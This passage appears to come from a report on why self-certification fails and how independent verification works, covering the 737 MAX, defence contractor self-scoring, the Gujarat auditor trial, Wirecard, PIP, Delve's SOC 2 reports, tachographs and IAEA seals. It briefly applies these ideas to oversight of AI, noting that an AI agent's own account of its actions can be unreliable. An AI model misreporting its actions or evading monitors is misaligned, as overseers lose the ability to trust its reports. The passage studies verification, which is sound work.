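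Even with perfect evidence, a certifier could have approved the aircraft, because it satisfied the rules as the FAA applied them, and those rules relied on a mistaken assumption about pilots. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said in remarks that Good Morning America quoted. Still, the simulator result was a direct warning that the assumption was wrong, and it never reached the people who could have acted on it.

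In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. The agency still delegates certification work because it has far too few engineers to do it all itself. In 2019, the FAA had also taken back the final sign-off of each finished 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of that work, with the two taking alternate weeks.

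### Defence contractors' security scores

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, sends sensitive but unclassified information to many thousands of companies. These companies must meet 110 security requirements, on matters such as passwords, access and incident reporting. For years the department mostly took their word that they did. Each company scored itself, starting from 110 points and subtracting up to five for each requirement it had not met, with a lowest possible score of −203.

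Outside reviews found worse results than the contractors' own assessments. The department's inspector general audited some contractors in 2019 and found that they had not consistently put required protections in place, including multifactor authentication and strong passwords. The sample was too small to give an industry-wide failure rate. In a later case, MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142 and that it had fully met only 22% of the requirements. The company left the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025, it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claim, which had begun with a whistleblower.

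The original 104 might have been an honest mistake or the kind of wishful judgement that Moore and colleagues found in their experiments, but leaving it in place for eleven months after the consultant's report is harder to excuse.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC) was the department's attempt to move beyond self-scoring. Its first phase, which began in November 2025, still relied mainly on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, the second phase would have required many contractors to pass an assessment by an accredited outside company, with government assessors handling the most sensitive work. On 13 July 2026, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the suspension of this second phase, saying that the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs" and was driving innovative companies out of the defence industry. Byte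 Back (2026) reports that officials were also told to remove requirements for outside assessment from new solicitations and existing contracts. The security requirements still apply, and for now the department is enforcing them through self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections.

The argument over the suspension is largely about the cost of the outside assessment. Troutman (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that third-party certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. For a company with one modest contract, that could easily be more than the contract is worth. However, Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, an article from a security company that sells CMMC services, describes an investigation by the trade outlet Federal News Network that questioned the department's reasoning. The outlet had seen internal summaries of 997 responses to the department's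 request for comments. Many of the expenses respondents described were for software, specialised systems and documentation, although some respondents objected to the price of the assessment.

A contractor that already meets the 110 requirements has to pay only for someone to confirm it. If the upcoming assessment forces a contractor to buy security that its contract has required for years, much of the bill is for overdue compliance, and its earlier self-assessment was probably too generous. The responses are not enough to establish how common this is, because the respondents were not a random sample and all had an interest in the outcome.

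In September, however, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than half of the 1,100-plus responses it had received favoured the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). She also wanted the programme to focus less on assessments at a single point in time. That is a fair criticism of outside assessment too, since a contractor can improve its security for the assessor's visit and let it slip afterwards.

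*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that contractors' self-assessed scores had reached a record high, even though the contractors doubted their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described a similar pattern in two surveys. The companies behind those surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products or services to contractors, so they benefit if contractors worry. But we would also expect scores to rise if a better score helps to win contracts and few people check it.

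Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October a task force had set out short- and medium-term options, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and a narrower restart of the second phase. At the end of that month, the department had approved none of these options and had set no new date. The self-scoring that CMMC was meant to replace therefore remained the main source of evidence as the original November deadline approached.

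### How the truth came out

In most of these cases, a measurement that the firm did not control revealed the truth. Volkswagen did not control the instruments in the researchers' cars. Boeing could not edit the data on the flight recorders, and the recorder from the first crash showed the software pushing the nose down more than 20 times. In the weeks after the Grenfell fire, the British government commissioned its own large-scale tests, and a wall combining polyethylene-cored panels with plastic foam insulation failed in under nine minutes.

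Daihatsu is the clearest exception, since a whistleblower exposed it before any outside measurement did. A whistleblower also started the case against MORSECORP. Insiders may therefore be as important as outside measurement, especially where the misconduct is false paperwork about a product that is more or less sound. An outsider who crash-tested a typical Daihatsu would have found that the car was safe and would have had no reason to check its paperwork.

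Routine checks missed Volkswagen's software through about six years of American certification, and the misleading results for Arconic's panels stood for twelve years, until the Grenfell Tower fire. Regulators and certifiers issued certificates throughout, while relying on the firms to choose the samples, supply the surrounding facts or provide the test results.

In several cases, the firm already had accurate evidence. Arconic had the result of the cassette test, Boeing had the simulator result, and Volkswagen knew what its software did. These firms would have learned nothing from better instruments. Outsiders needed either a right to see the firm's complete record or a way to measure the product without the firm's help.

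### The cases nobody hears about

Five scandals are poor evidence of how often self-testing fails, because journalists and official inquiries investigate disasters rather than factories that report their figures correctly. Self-declaration is so common that even a low failure rate would produce a steady supply of scandals. Successes come to light only by accident. The BMW that the West Virginia researchers drove went through the same certification system as the Volkswagens, and it generally performed on the road as certified. Most of the Daihatsu models also turned out to be safe.

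The bias also runs the other way, because successful fraud leaves no scandal. Some of these frauds lasted a decade or more before a chance event exposed them. The International Council on Clean Transportation caught Volkswagen by accident. It had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. If it had chosen different cars, the software might have stayed hidden for years longer.

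To estimate a failure rate, somebody has to choose firms at random, measure them independently and compare the results with what the firms reported. Duflo and colleagues did something close to this in Gujarat, where independent re-measurement of the factories' pollution revealed the false readings. The auditors who had reported those readings worked for outside firms that the factories had hired and paid.

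## Does hiring an independent auditor solve the problem?

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The state's High Court set up the system because government inspections seemed to be failing, and it included rules to prevent several abuses. An audit firm had to renew its certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But each factory still chose and paid its own auditor.

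The regulators, auditors and factories that Duflo and colleagues spoke to all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### A trial with 473 factories

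Together with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private audit firms. A random draw put 233 of them under the new arrangement and left the other 240, the control group, under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
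- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported, enough to cover proper sampling and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits, which typically came about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

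Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of control plants without warning the auditors there. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

In the control group, the auditors' figures for airborne particles were suspiciously alike. They reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings complied, and the auditors reported a further 29% as compliant when they were not.

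Under the new arrangement, false passes fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about five. If we assume that auditors never failed a reading that complied, we can roughly estimate how much a pass should have raised the regulator's confidence that a reading complied. Under the old arrangement, auditors passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit, so a pass raised that confidence only from 56% to 66%. Under the new one, they passed about 14% of such readings, and a pass raised it from 62% to 92%.

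In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once. The same firm was less likely to report a pass when the central pool paid it, so the reform did not work by finding more honest auditors.

Factories in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, against an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

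Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

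The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would have worked alone. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass part of it back to the factory. Re-checks would deter little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Even with random assignment, the old fee would not have covered the cost of the samples.

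There is some evidence about the effect of paying auditors for accuracy, which began a year after the trial's other changes. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants immediately jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump at control plants. But the researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the jump. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges checking the auditors might eventually have begun colluding with them.

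### Who should pay?

Gujarat's old arrangement was ordinary. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. English local government is a partial exception, since a central body has long appointed auditors for most councils and set the scale of fees. But those audits fell years behind in the early 2020s, partly because the centrally set fees had become too low to attract enough firms.

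The audited party usually pays because it needs the certificate and because the people who rely on certificates are scattered. A thousand investors might benefit from a careful audit, but each would rather let the others pay. A levy can solve this, and it doesn't matter much if the money still comes from the audited firms. If every factory in Gujarat had to pay into a common pool, no single factory could pick a lenient auditor or withhold the fee from a strict one. Proposals for auditing AI developers also have to settle who pays the auditor.

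Credit ratings give some further evidence that payment affects judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Rotation, which forces a client to change auditors every few years, is a popular alternative. It may weaken the personal loyalties that feed unconscious bias. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of the readings were false passes. An auditor that has to leave one factory needs another to hire it, so leniency still helps it win work. Rotation is also expensive where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

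All of these remedies work by making the auditor more willing to report what it finds. Unwillingness to report was most of the problem in Gujarat, where the auditors took their own samples. In many other audits, even a willing auditor sees mainly what the client has arranged for it to see.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth more than €20 billion when it joined the country's main share index in 2018. The accounting firm EY approved its accounts for about a decade. Much of its reported profit came from partner companies that supposedly processed card payments in countries where Wirecard had no licence. Wirecard said a trustee held the proceeds in bank accounts, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines.

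By early 2020, the Financial Times had published years of reports questioning this business, and a special audit by KPMG, another accounting firm, had failed to confirm that it was real. EY then sought confirmation from the two Philippine banks themselves. Both replied that the documents showing the deposits were false. On 18 June, Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence of €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Four days later, the company said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. In 2022, a Munich court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, denies fraud and says that other people diverted real money.

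EY was a separate firm throughout, but for the earlier years it relied on the Singapore trustee's word for the balances without getting confirmation directly from the bank. A Singapore court later convicted the trustee firm's director of falsifying letters about the money. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in the 2016 to 2018 audits. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest businesses.

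EY called the affair an elaborate fraud designed to deceive it, which seems to be true but doesn't explain why the deception lasted so long. Asking the banks directly ended it in 2020, and EY could have asked them in any earlier year. A new auditor might not have helped, since it could have received the same letters from the same trustee. Germany's 2021 reform still relied heavily on rules for auditors, including requiring companies to change audit firms after ten years, tightening limits on selling advice to audit clients and increasing auditors' liability for mistakes.

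### Eight announced visits

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required an approved outside body to certify PIP's quality system, and PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do it. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines agency found that PIP had been filling most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved silicone. A court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

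The Court of Justice of the European Union described TÜV Rheinland's oversight of PIP in a 2017 judgment on a German patient's claim for damages. The firm made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. Mas had told the police that his staff used the notice to hide all traces of the unapproved silicone. This was staging, much like Volkswagen's, but PIP did not need software to recognise the test because it knew the date beforehand.

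The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. This is plausible, because a company that buys far less approved silicone than its implants require must be filling them with something else. TÜV Rheinland could also have asked the supplier of the approved silicone how much it had sold to PIP. The supplier had no obvious reason to lie, and PIP could not have altered the supplier's reply.

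The court held that the law then in force did not impose a general duty on certifiers to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But a certifier had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. TÜV Rheinland has said that it followed the rules and was itself a victim of the fraud. French courts have been stricter, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

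The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices closed much of this gap by requiring certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, at random times, and to test samples of the devices or of the production process during the visit. A manufacturer can still cheat between visits, but it can no longer hide the evidence for a scheduled inspection and be sure that inspectors won't return before the next one.

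Unannounced visits would probably have helped in Gujarat too. Auditors in both groups arranged their dates with the plants in advance, and only the re-checks were unannounced. Duflo and colleagues note that a plant could turn on its pollution controls, or run its boiler more gently, on the day of an audit.

### Asking the bank directly

Auditors have long used a procedure called confirmation to avoid relying on evidence that passes through the client's hands. The auditor writes to an outsider who knows the facts, such as a bank or a customer, and the outsider writes back. International standards already required auditors to keep control of this process before Wirecard collapsed.

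*AS 2310* (2023) is a more demanding version from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The standard applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor must select the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. If a bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask for it again, and if no new reply comes, the auditor must treat the bank as not having answered.

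The standard also covers the electronic services through which many auditors now send confirmations, since such a service could in principle change a message on its way. The auditor has to find out whether the service's protections against interception and alteration work. It must also examine any ownership, contractual or other business ties between the service and the company. If the company could override the protections, the auditor should not use the service, even if nobody has shown that the company tampered with anything.

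For cash held by others, the auditor has to get confirmation or look directly at the outsider's records, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. The rule is looser for unpaid customer invoices. If experience suggests that customers won't reply to confirmation requests, the auditor may instead use shipping documents, records of later payments and other papers that the company received from outsiders. These papers are weaker evidence because the company has held them.

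The wording of the request also matters. A bank clerk who receives a letter stating a balance of €50 million may sign it without checking. A form that leaves the figure blank for the bank to fill in may give more reliable evidence, but fewer recipients reply. The weakest kind of request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Silence might then mean that the figure is right or that the recipient threw the letter away. The standard does not accept such requests as sufficient on their own.

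None of this helps if the outsider takes part in the fraud. Wirecard's trustee was nominally an outsider, and an auditor who wrote to it directly would have received a false answer even though the route was secure. The PCAOB's standard addresses this by directing auditors to consider anything they know about a respondent's knowledge, motives and freedom from bias. But an auditor may not know who is dishonest. Even a genuine bank has employees who can take bribes, and the two Philippine banks said some of their own staff appeared to have been involved in the false documents.

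Confirmation is also better at exposing things that do not exist than at finding things the company has hidden. An auditor can ask a bank about an account on the company's list, but it cannot write to a lender it has never heard of, so a company can conceal a debt by leaving the lender off the list. The standard suggests asking known banks about loans, guarantees and other dealings with the company, but this helps only if the hidden debt is with one of those banks.

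### The allegations against Delve

Business customers commonly ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security measures. A Type II report also covers whether the measures worked over a period of months. To save time, many suppliers pay an outside company to prepare much of the evidence for the auditor, including organising documents and collecting screenshots.

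Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells such a service and says it has more than 1,700 customers. In March 2026, an anonymous customer writing as DeepDelver accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and giving customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place (*Delve*, 2026). The accusations rest partly on leaked draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found the same sentence about security software in 493.

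The more serious allegation concerns the findings. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents because there had been none, and all omitted the same word from that statement. Every report also stated that the company had lost no customers and made no significant changes to its key staff. According to DeepDelver, some drafts contained the auditor's tests and final opinion before the client had supplied a description of its own business.

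Delve denies wrongdoing. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the security measures and issue the final reports. It attributes the similarities to standard lists of measures and to templates that the auditors provide, and describes the minutes and other documents as starting points that customers must review and correct. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Delve co-founder Karun Kaushik said that the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context".

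Templates could easily explain why hundreds of reports describe the same security measures in the same words, but they explain less well why the findings about what had happened at 259 different companies were identical. However, the leaked documents were drafts, and an auditor could in principle have done real tests and rewritten the conclusions before signing. Delve says the customer receives a draft report before the auditor tests the measures. Comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' working papers would settle much of the dispute.

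No regulator had taken action against Delve by 4 April 2026, according to Analytics Drift (2026), a technology news site. The start-up investor Y Combinator had removed the company from its programme, which Delve's other founder described as "parting ways".

Customers of other platforms can check for the same problem without waiting for an official finding. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises them to confirm that their auditor designed its own tests, received no conclusions drafted in advance, and has no business ties to the platform. It also suggests picking five to ten security measures at random and checking that the evidence for them exists. The PCAOB's standard does not apply to SOC 2 reports, but it would be sensible to borrow its test for intermediaries. Because the audited company pays the platform, an auditor should ask whether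 either of them could change the file before it arrives.

### Remedies for the judge and for the evidence

An independent auditor offers some protection against a dishonest client, but how much depends on where the auditor gets its evidence. The main remedies also differ in where the evidence comes from.

| Remedy | What it acts on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | The judge | The client supplies false documents or stages the visit |
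| A fixed fee from a common pool | The judge | The client pays a bribe, or the fee is too low for proper work |
| Rotation | The judge | The new auditor also wants to please clients, and sees the same documents |
| Pay for accuracy | The judge | Nobody has an independent reading to compare with the auditor's |
| Direct confirmation | The evidence | The outsider lies, or the company hides the item altogether |
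| Unannounced visits | The evidence | The client cheats between visits |
| Unannounced re-measurement | Both | The people re-measuring collude with the auditor |

Re-measurement appears under both because it produces a second set of readings and exposes auditors who falsified the first. That may be why the Gujarat package worked so well, although the experiment cannot prove it. The package was also affordable there. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300.

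Changing who appoints and pays auditors can help a lot when they collect their own evidence. When the evidence comes through the client, direct confirmation and surprise visits should probably come first, because even a perfectly impartial auditor would have read the trustee's letters at Wirecard and toured a tidied factory at PIP. But these checks can only be occasional. For a plant in the Gujarat trial that received all three of its yearly audit visits and one re-check, nobody checked the chimney on the other 361 days.

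## How can a sealed device keep evidence honest on the certified party's own premises?

Evidence of compliance is produced in places that the certified party owns and staffs, such as factories, lorries and computer rooms, and an inspector cannot always be present. One answer is to leave a recorder on site inside a protected boundary, a physical or electronic barrier that stops the owner from changing how the device records evidence. As with the factory's meter, a breakable barrier is enough if the damage shows.

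### Two rules from computer security

Computer engineers worked out early what such a boundary requires. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, addressed a problem of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a legitimate user who wrote programs to reach other people's secrets. The proposed defence was a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

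- It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can change it can also change its verdicts.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs have to be as trustworthy as the mechanism itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The same requirements apply to the factory's smoke meter. The factory must not be able to adjust the meter without being detected, no smoke may leave through an unmetered chimney, and the meter must be simple enough for an outside engineer to check all of it.

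Anderson found that a Honeywell computer of the time met none of the three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with this restriction suspended, even while working on a user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely, and people testing its security had broken in several times.

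The other classic rule is that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. It comes from *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), in which David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that businesses worry less about secrets leaking than about false entries in their books. Their model lets users change important data only through approved procedures, each of which must write to a log that users can add to but not edit. Someone has to certify that each procedure does what it should. If that person could also run it, a dishonest clerk could approve a flawed payment procedure and then exploit the flaw. The rule can still fail if the certifier and the person who runs the procedure conspire.

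### The flight recorder

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) takes the aircraft flight recorder as its model of a trustworthy record. The manufacturer seals the recorder, and an independent investigator later opens it under supervision, so the recording does not depend on the crew's word. An AI agent's own account of its actions is more like a logbook the crew write themselves.

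The airline owns and maintains the flight recorder, and may be the first to have charge of it after a crash. The casing protects the data from impact and fire more than from tampering by the airline's engineers. The eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, in the US federal regulations, makes the operator responsible for preserving the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody. Guidance from CARC, Jordan's aviation regulator, says that nobody should open, power up or copy a recorder before the official read-out, because of the risk of damage.

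Overwriting has been a bigger problem than tampering for cockpit voice recorders. They record over their oldest audio, and many hold only the last two hours. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an NTSB letter listing 17 events in which the relevant audio was overwritten while the aircraft remained in operation, sometimes because the event was reported late. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends the recording time to 25 hours on many newly built aircraft. The NTSB has also pressed for protection against people switching recorders off, accidentally or deliberately. A recorder with an accessible off switch fails Anderson's second requirement, however strong its casing.

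Access to the recordings is tightly restricted. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, Congress forbids the board to release any cockpit audio, though the board publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. A former NTSB chairman, writing for Informa Markets, recalls that even he needed an escort to enter the recorder laboratory. Under federal rules in the eCFR, the FAA does not use the cockpit voice recording to fine anyone or take away a licence.

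These limits give crews less reason to interfere with the recorder, but they also make it an imperfect model for certification. Investigators use the recorder to explain accidents, and hardly anyone on board expects to need a false recording, whereas a haulage company has a reason to want one every working day.

### The tachograph in the lorry

The European Union limits how long lorry and coach drivers may work without rest. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) reports that staff account for 30–40% of a transport firm's operating costs, so a firm whose drivers skip their rest can undercut its competitors. The Commission estimated that 5–9% of drivers might be breaking the rules at any time.

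Inspectors rely mainly on the tachograph, a recorder that about six million vehicles carried by the end of 2010. A sensor at the gearbox detects the vehicle's motion and sends an encrypted signal along a cable to a unit in the cab. The unit stores the driver's hours, uses cryptographic keys to protect them, and copies them to the driver's personal smart card. An approved workshop installs and calibrates the equipment and seals the sensor. Officers can read the record at the roadside or at the company's offices.

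Enforcement bodies widely agreed that this digital system, compulsory in new vehicles since May 2006, was much better than its predecessor, which drew the driver's hours on a waxed paper disc. But the Commission still found many ways around it:

- Police forces reported devices that distorted the signal from the motion sensor, some of them on open sale. Two European groups of traffic police and road inspectors put this at around 30% of tachograph offences.
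- The same groups attributed around 40% of tachograph fraud to driver cards. Drivers obtained extra cards by reporting theirs lost, or borrowed a colleague's.
- No common standard governed the seals. Some were fragile and easy to forge, and fakes were on sale online.
- Some workshops were dishonest or careless. Inspectors were particularly concerned about transport companies that owned the workshops calibrating their own lorries.

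The two percentages were informal estimates, and nobody had measured the total amount of fraud. Still, most of these methods did not alter the stored record. A borrowed card, for example, produces a genuine record of the wrong person's hours. The company-owned workshop is almost exactly what Clark and Wilson's rule forbids, since the company that runs the lorry also certifies its recorder.

The EU has since tightened the system. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), workshops must check that the sensor on the gearbox is the one registered in the cab unit, and must keep any findings of broken seals or manipulation devices on file for at least two years. The newer "smart" tachograph also uses satellite positioning and can send data to roadside officers to help them choose which lorries to stop, which the European Commission (2020) calls remote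 early detection. According to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2025), lorries working outside their home country had to replace older tachographs with the second version of the smart device from January 2025. The 2011 figures therefore describe equipment that is being phased out, and fraud may now be much rarer or may just take different forms.

### Seals and cameras in nuclear plants

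The owner of a nuclear plant may have the backing of a government. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and 191 states have agreements that allow such checks, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors visit only from time to time, so between visits the agency depends on equipment it leaves behind. In 2023 it maintained 1,376 cameras and verified 26,000 seals.

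The simplest seal is a metal cap and base that close a loop of wire around a container. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* explains that both parts have unique markings on the inside. An inspector first checks the wire and the container for damage, then cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the markings with earlier images. This kind of seal makes it hard to hide that someone has opened the container, but it doesn't stop them from opening it.

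The IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook also describes an electronic seal that sends a pulse of light around a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second and records every opening. If someone breaks into its housing, the seal erases the secret keys that authenticate its data, so the intruder cannot use the seal to forge convincing records. (Designers have proposed similar enclosures for AI chips.) An outside body tests every authorised sealing system for weaknesses. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the agency often covers a possible diversion route with two different types of device, so that a trick that defeats one should not defeat the other.

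Sometimes the host owns the equipment as well as the building. The handbook describes a plutonium plant where the inspectors share the operator's network of 142 neutron detectors. Sharing saves money and reduces the staff's exposure to radiation, but it means the inspectors check the operator with equipment the operator owns.

*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes how the agency can still use such an instrument. The sensors and cables go inside enclosures that reveal tampering, under seals that the host may not open unless the IAEA is present. The IAEA approves and installs every software update. The equipment must authenticate its data cryptographically before the host can modify them, and specialists analyse the whole arrangement for weaknesses under the conditions in which the two sides will use it. Tolk and Zendel want the agency involved from the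 design stage because adding these protections later is expensive and may be impossible, a view Anderson had already reached about computers.

The analysis assumes that the host "must be viewed as a potential adversary" that knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can manufacture exact replacements for any enclosure it damages. Hosts find this frustrating and ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust hosts want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. People also ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment, and Tolk and Zendel say that "I don't know" is the only valid answer without adequate protections.

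If the host's equipment cannot meet these conditions, the agency may still use data from that equipment to check for consistency, or add other measures to make up for the weakness.

### A genuine reading that gives nothing away

Inspectors need to know that a reading is genuine, which is easier when they receive more data. But the more data they receive, the harder it is for the host to be sure that the equipment isn't carrying away its secrets, such as how an enrichment plant works.

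IAEA safeguards rules help protect detailed information about a country's facilities by limiting it to the agency's board and to staff who need it for their work. But a host may not want to rely on the discretion of foreign officials, so a better solution is for the device to report less. The handbook describes a monitor that measures radiation and gas pressure in the pipes of an enrichment plant and calculates how enriched the uranium is. Inspectors get a "go" or "no go" instead of the detailed measurements. The device reports twice a day that it is working, and it sends an alarm if it cannot confirm that the uranium is low-enriched.

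If the device encrypts its messages, the host cannot check what they contain. A digital signature without encryption would let the host read every message but not alter it undetected. However, Tolk and Zendel point out that a host who can read the data learns when the equipment has failed, and might take advantage of the failure.

For a similar reason, Tolk and Zendel advise the agency not to share its data until the operator has made its declaration. Suppose a container holds 10 kilograms of plutonium and the instrument, through ordinary measurement error, reads 9.95. An operator who saw the reading first could remove 50 grams and declare 9.95 kilograms, which would match the reading exactly.

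The conflict is sharpest with nuclear warheads, whose design is among a country's most closely guarded secrets. Researchers have built prototype "information barriers", which take detailed measurements inside a closed box and show only a green or red light. The inspector still worries that the host has rigged the green light, and the host worries that the box is storing the measurements. One proposed remedy is to make many identical boxes and let each side pick some at random to take apart.

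AI developers and their auditors have a similar problem. An auditor needs to know that the model being tested is the one customers use, while the developer wants to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In principle, a device could confirm that the two models match without revealing the weights, but both sides would have to trust the device.

### Three limits

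A protected boundary secures the record but not what reaches the sensor. The distorted signals in lorries are one example, and nuclear inspectors face the same problem. A camera with perfect seals and signatures will still record a picture placed in front of its lens to deceive inspectors. In 2011, the IAEA was developing a distance-measuring laser attachment to counter this. Tolk and Zendel warn that a host could change a radiation reading without touching the detector, by placing shielding or another source near it. The best defence is usually a second measurement that the same trick would not affect. For example, a tachograph can use satellite positioning to detect that a lorry is moving when its gearbox sensor indicates that it is parked.

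Tamper evidence also helps only if someone inspects it and knows which parts should be sealed. The Commission reported in 2011 that many officers who check lorries were poorly informed about this, and that some operators put seals on devices that did not need them to avoid fines. In one study, only 20 of 29 national authorities had completed their officers' training by 2009.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reports that after February 2021, inspectors could not access footage from cameras at Iranian nuclear sites. Iran said it would hand over the data if the 2015 nuclear deal was restored, and later told the agency to remove the cameras. The cameras may have worked perfectly, but inspectors still could not collect the evidence. The equipment did leave Iran with a cruder option than forging a record, because everyone could see that the footage was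 missing. Whether a visible gap deters anyone depends on how other countries respond.

Finally, whoever makes or maintains the device becomes a trusted party. Anderson worried that a manufacturer's staff could build in "trap doors", hidden ways around the controls, and concluded that nobody could rule them out while the manufacturer maintained the software. The recommended solution was to have people with full security clearance write the critical parts in a secure environment, which means fewer people have to be honest, though some still do. Tachographs depend on the workshops and on whoever holds the cryptographic keys. If a key leaks, the Commission noted, inspectors can no longer trust the data it certifies, even if every seal is intact.

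Moving trust to a manufacturer can still be worthwhile. A haulier gains directly when its driver skips his rest, while the company that makes the tachograph gains little and could lose its approval if it helped. But a manufacturer that sells to the firms its device monitors has a reason to please them, much as the auditors in Gujarat did, so somebody independent should examine the device too. Sokolov acknowledges that putting the recorder into a computer chip does not remove this problem, because the person relying on the record must then trust the chip's vendor and whoever checks the chip's statements.

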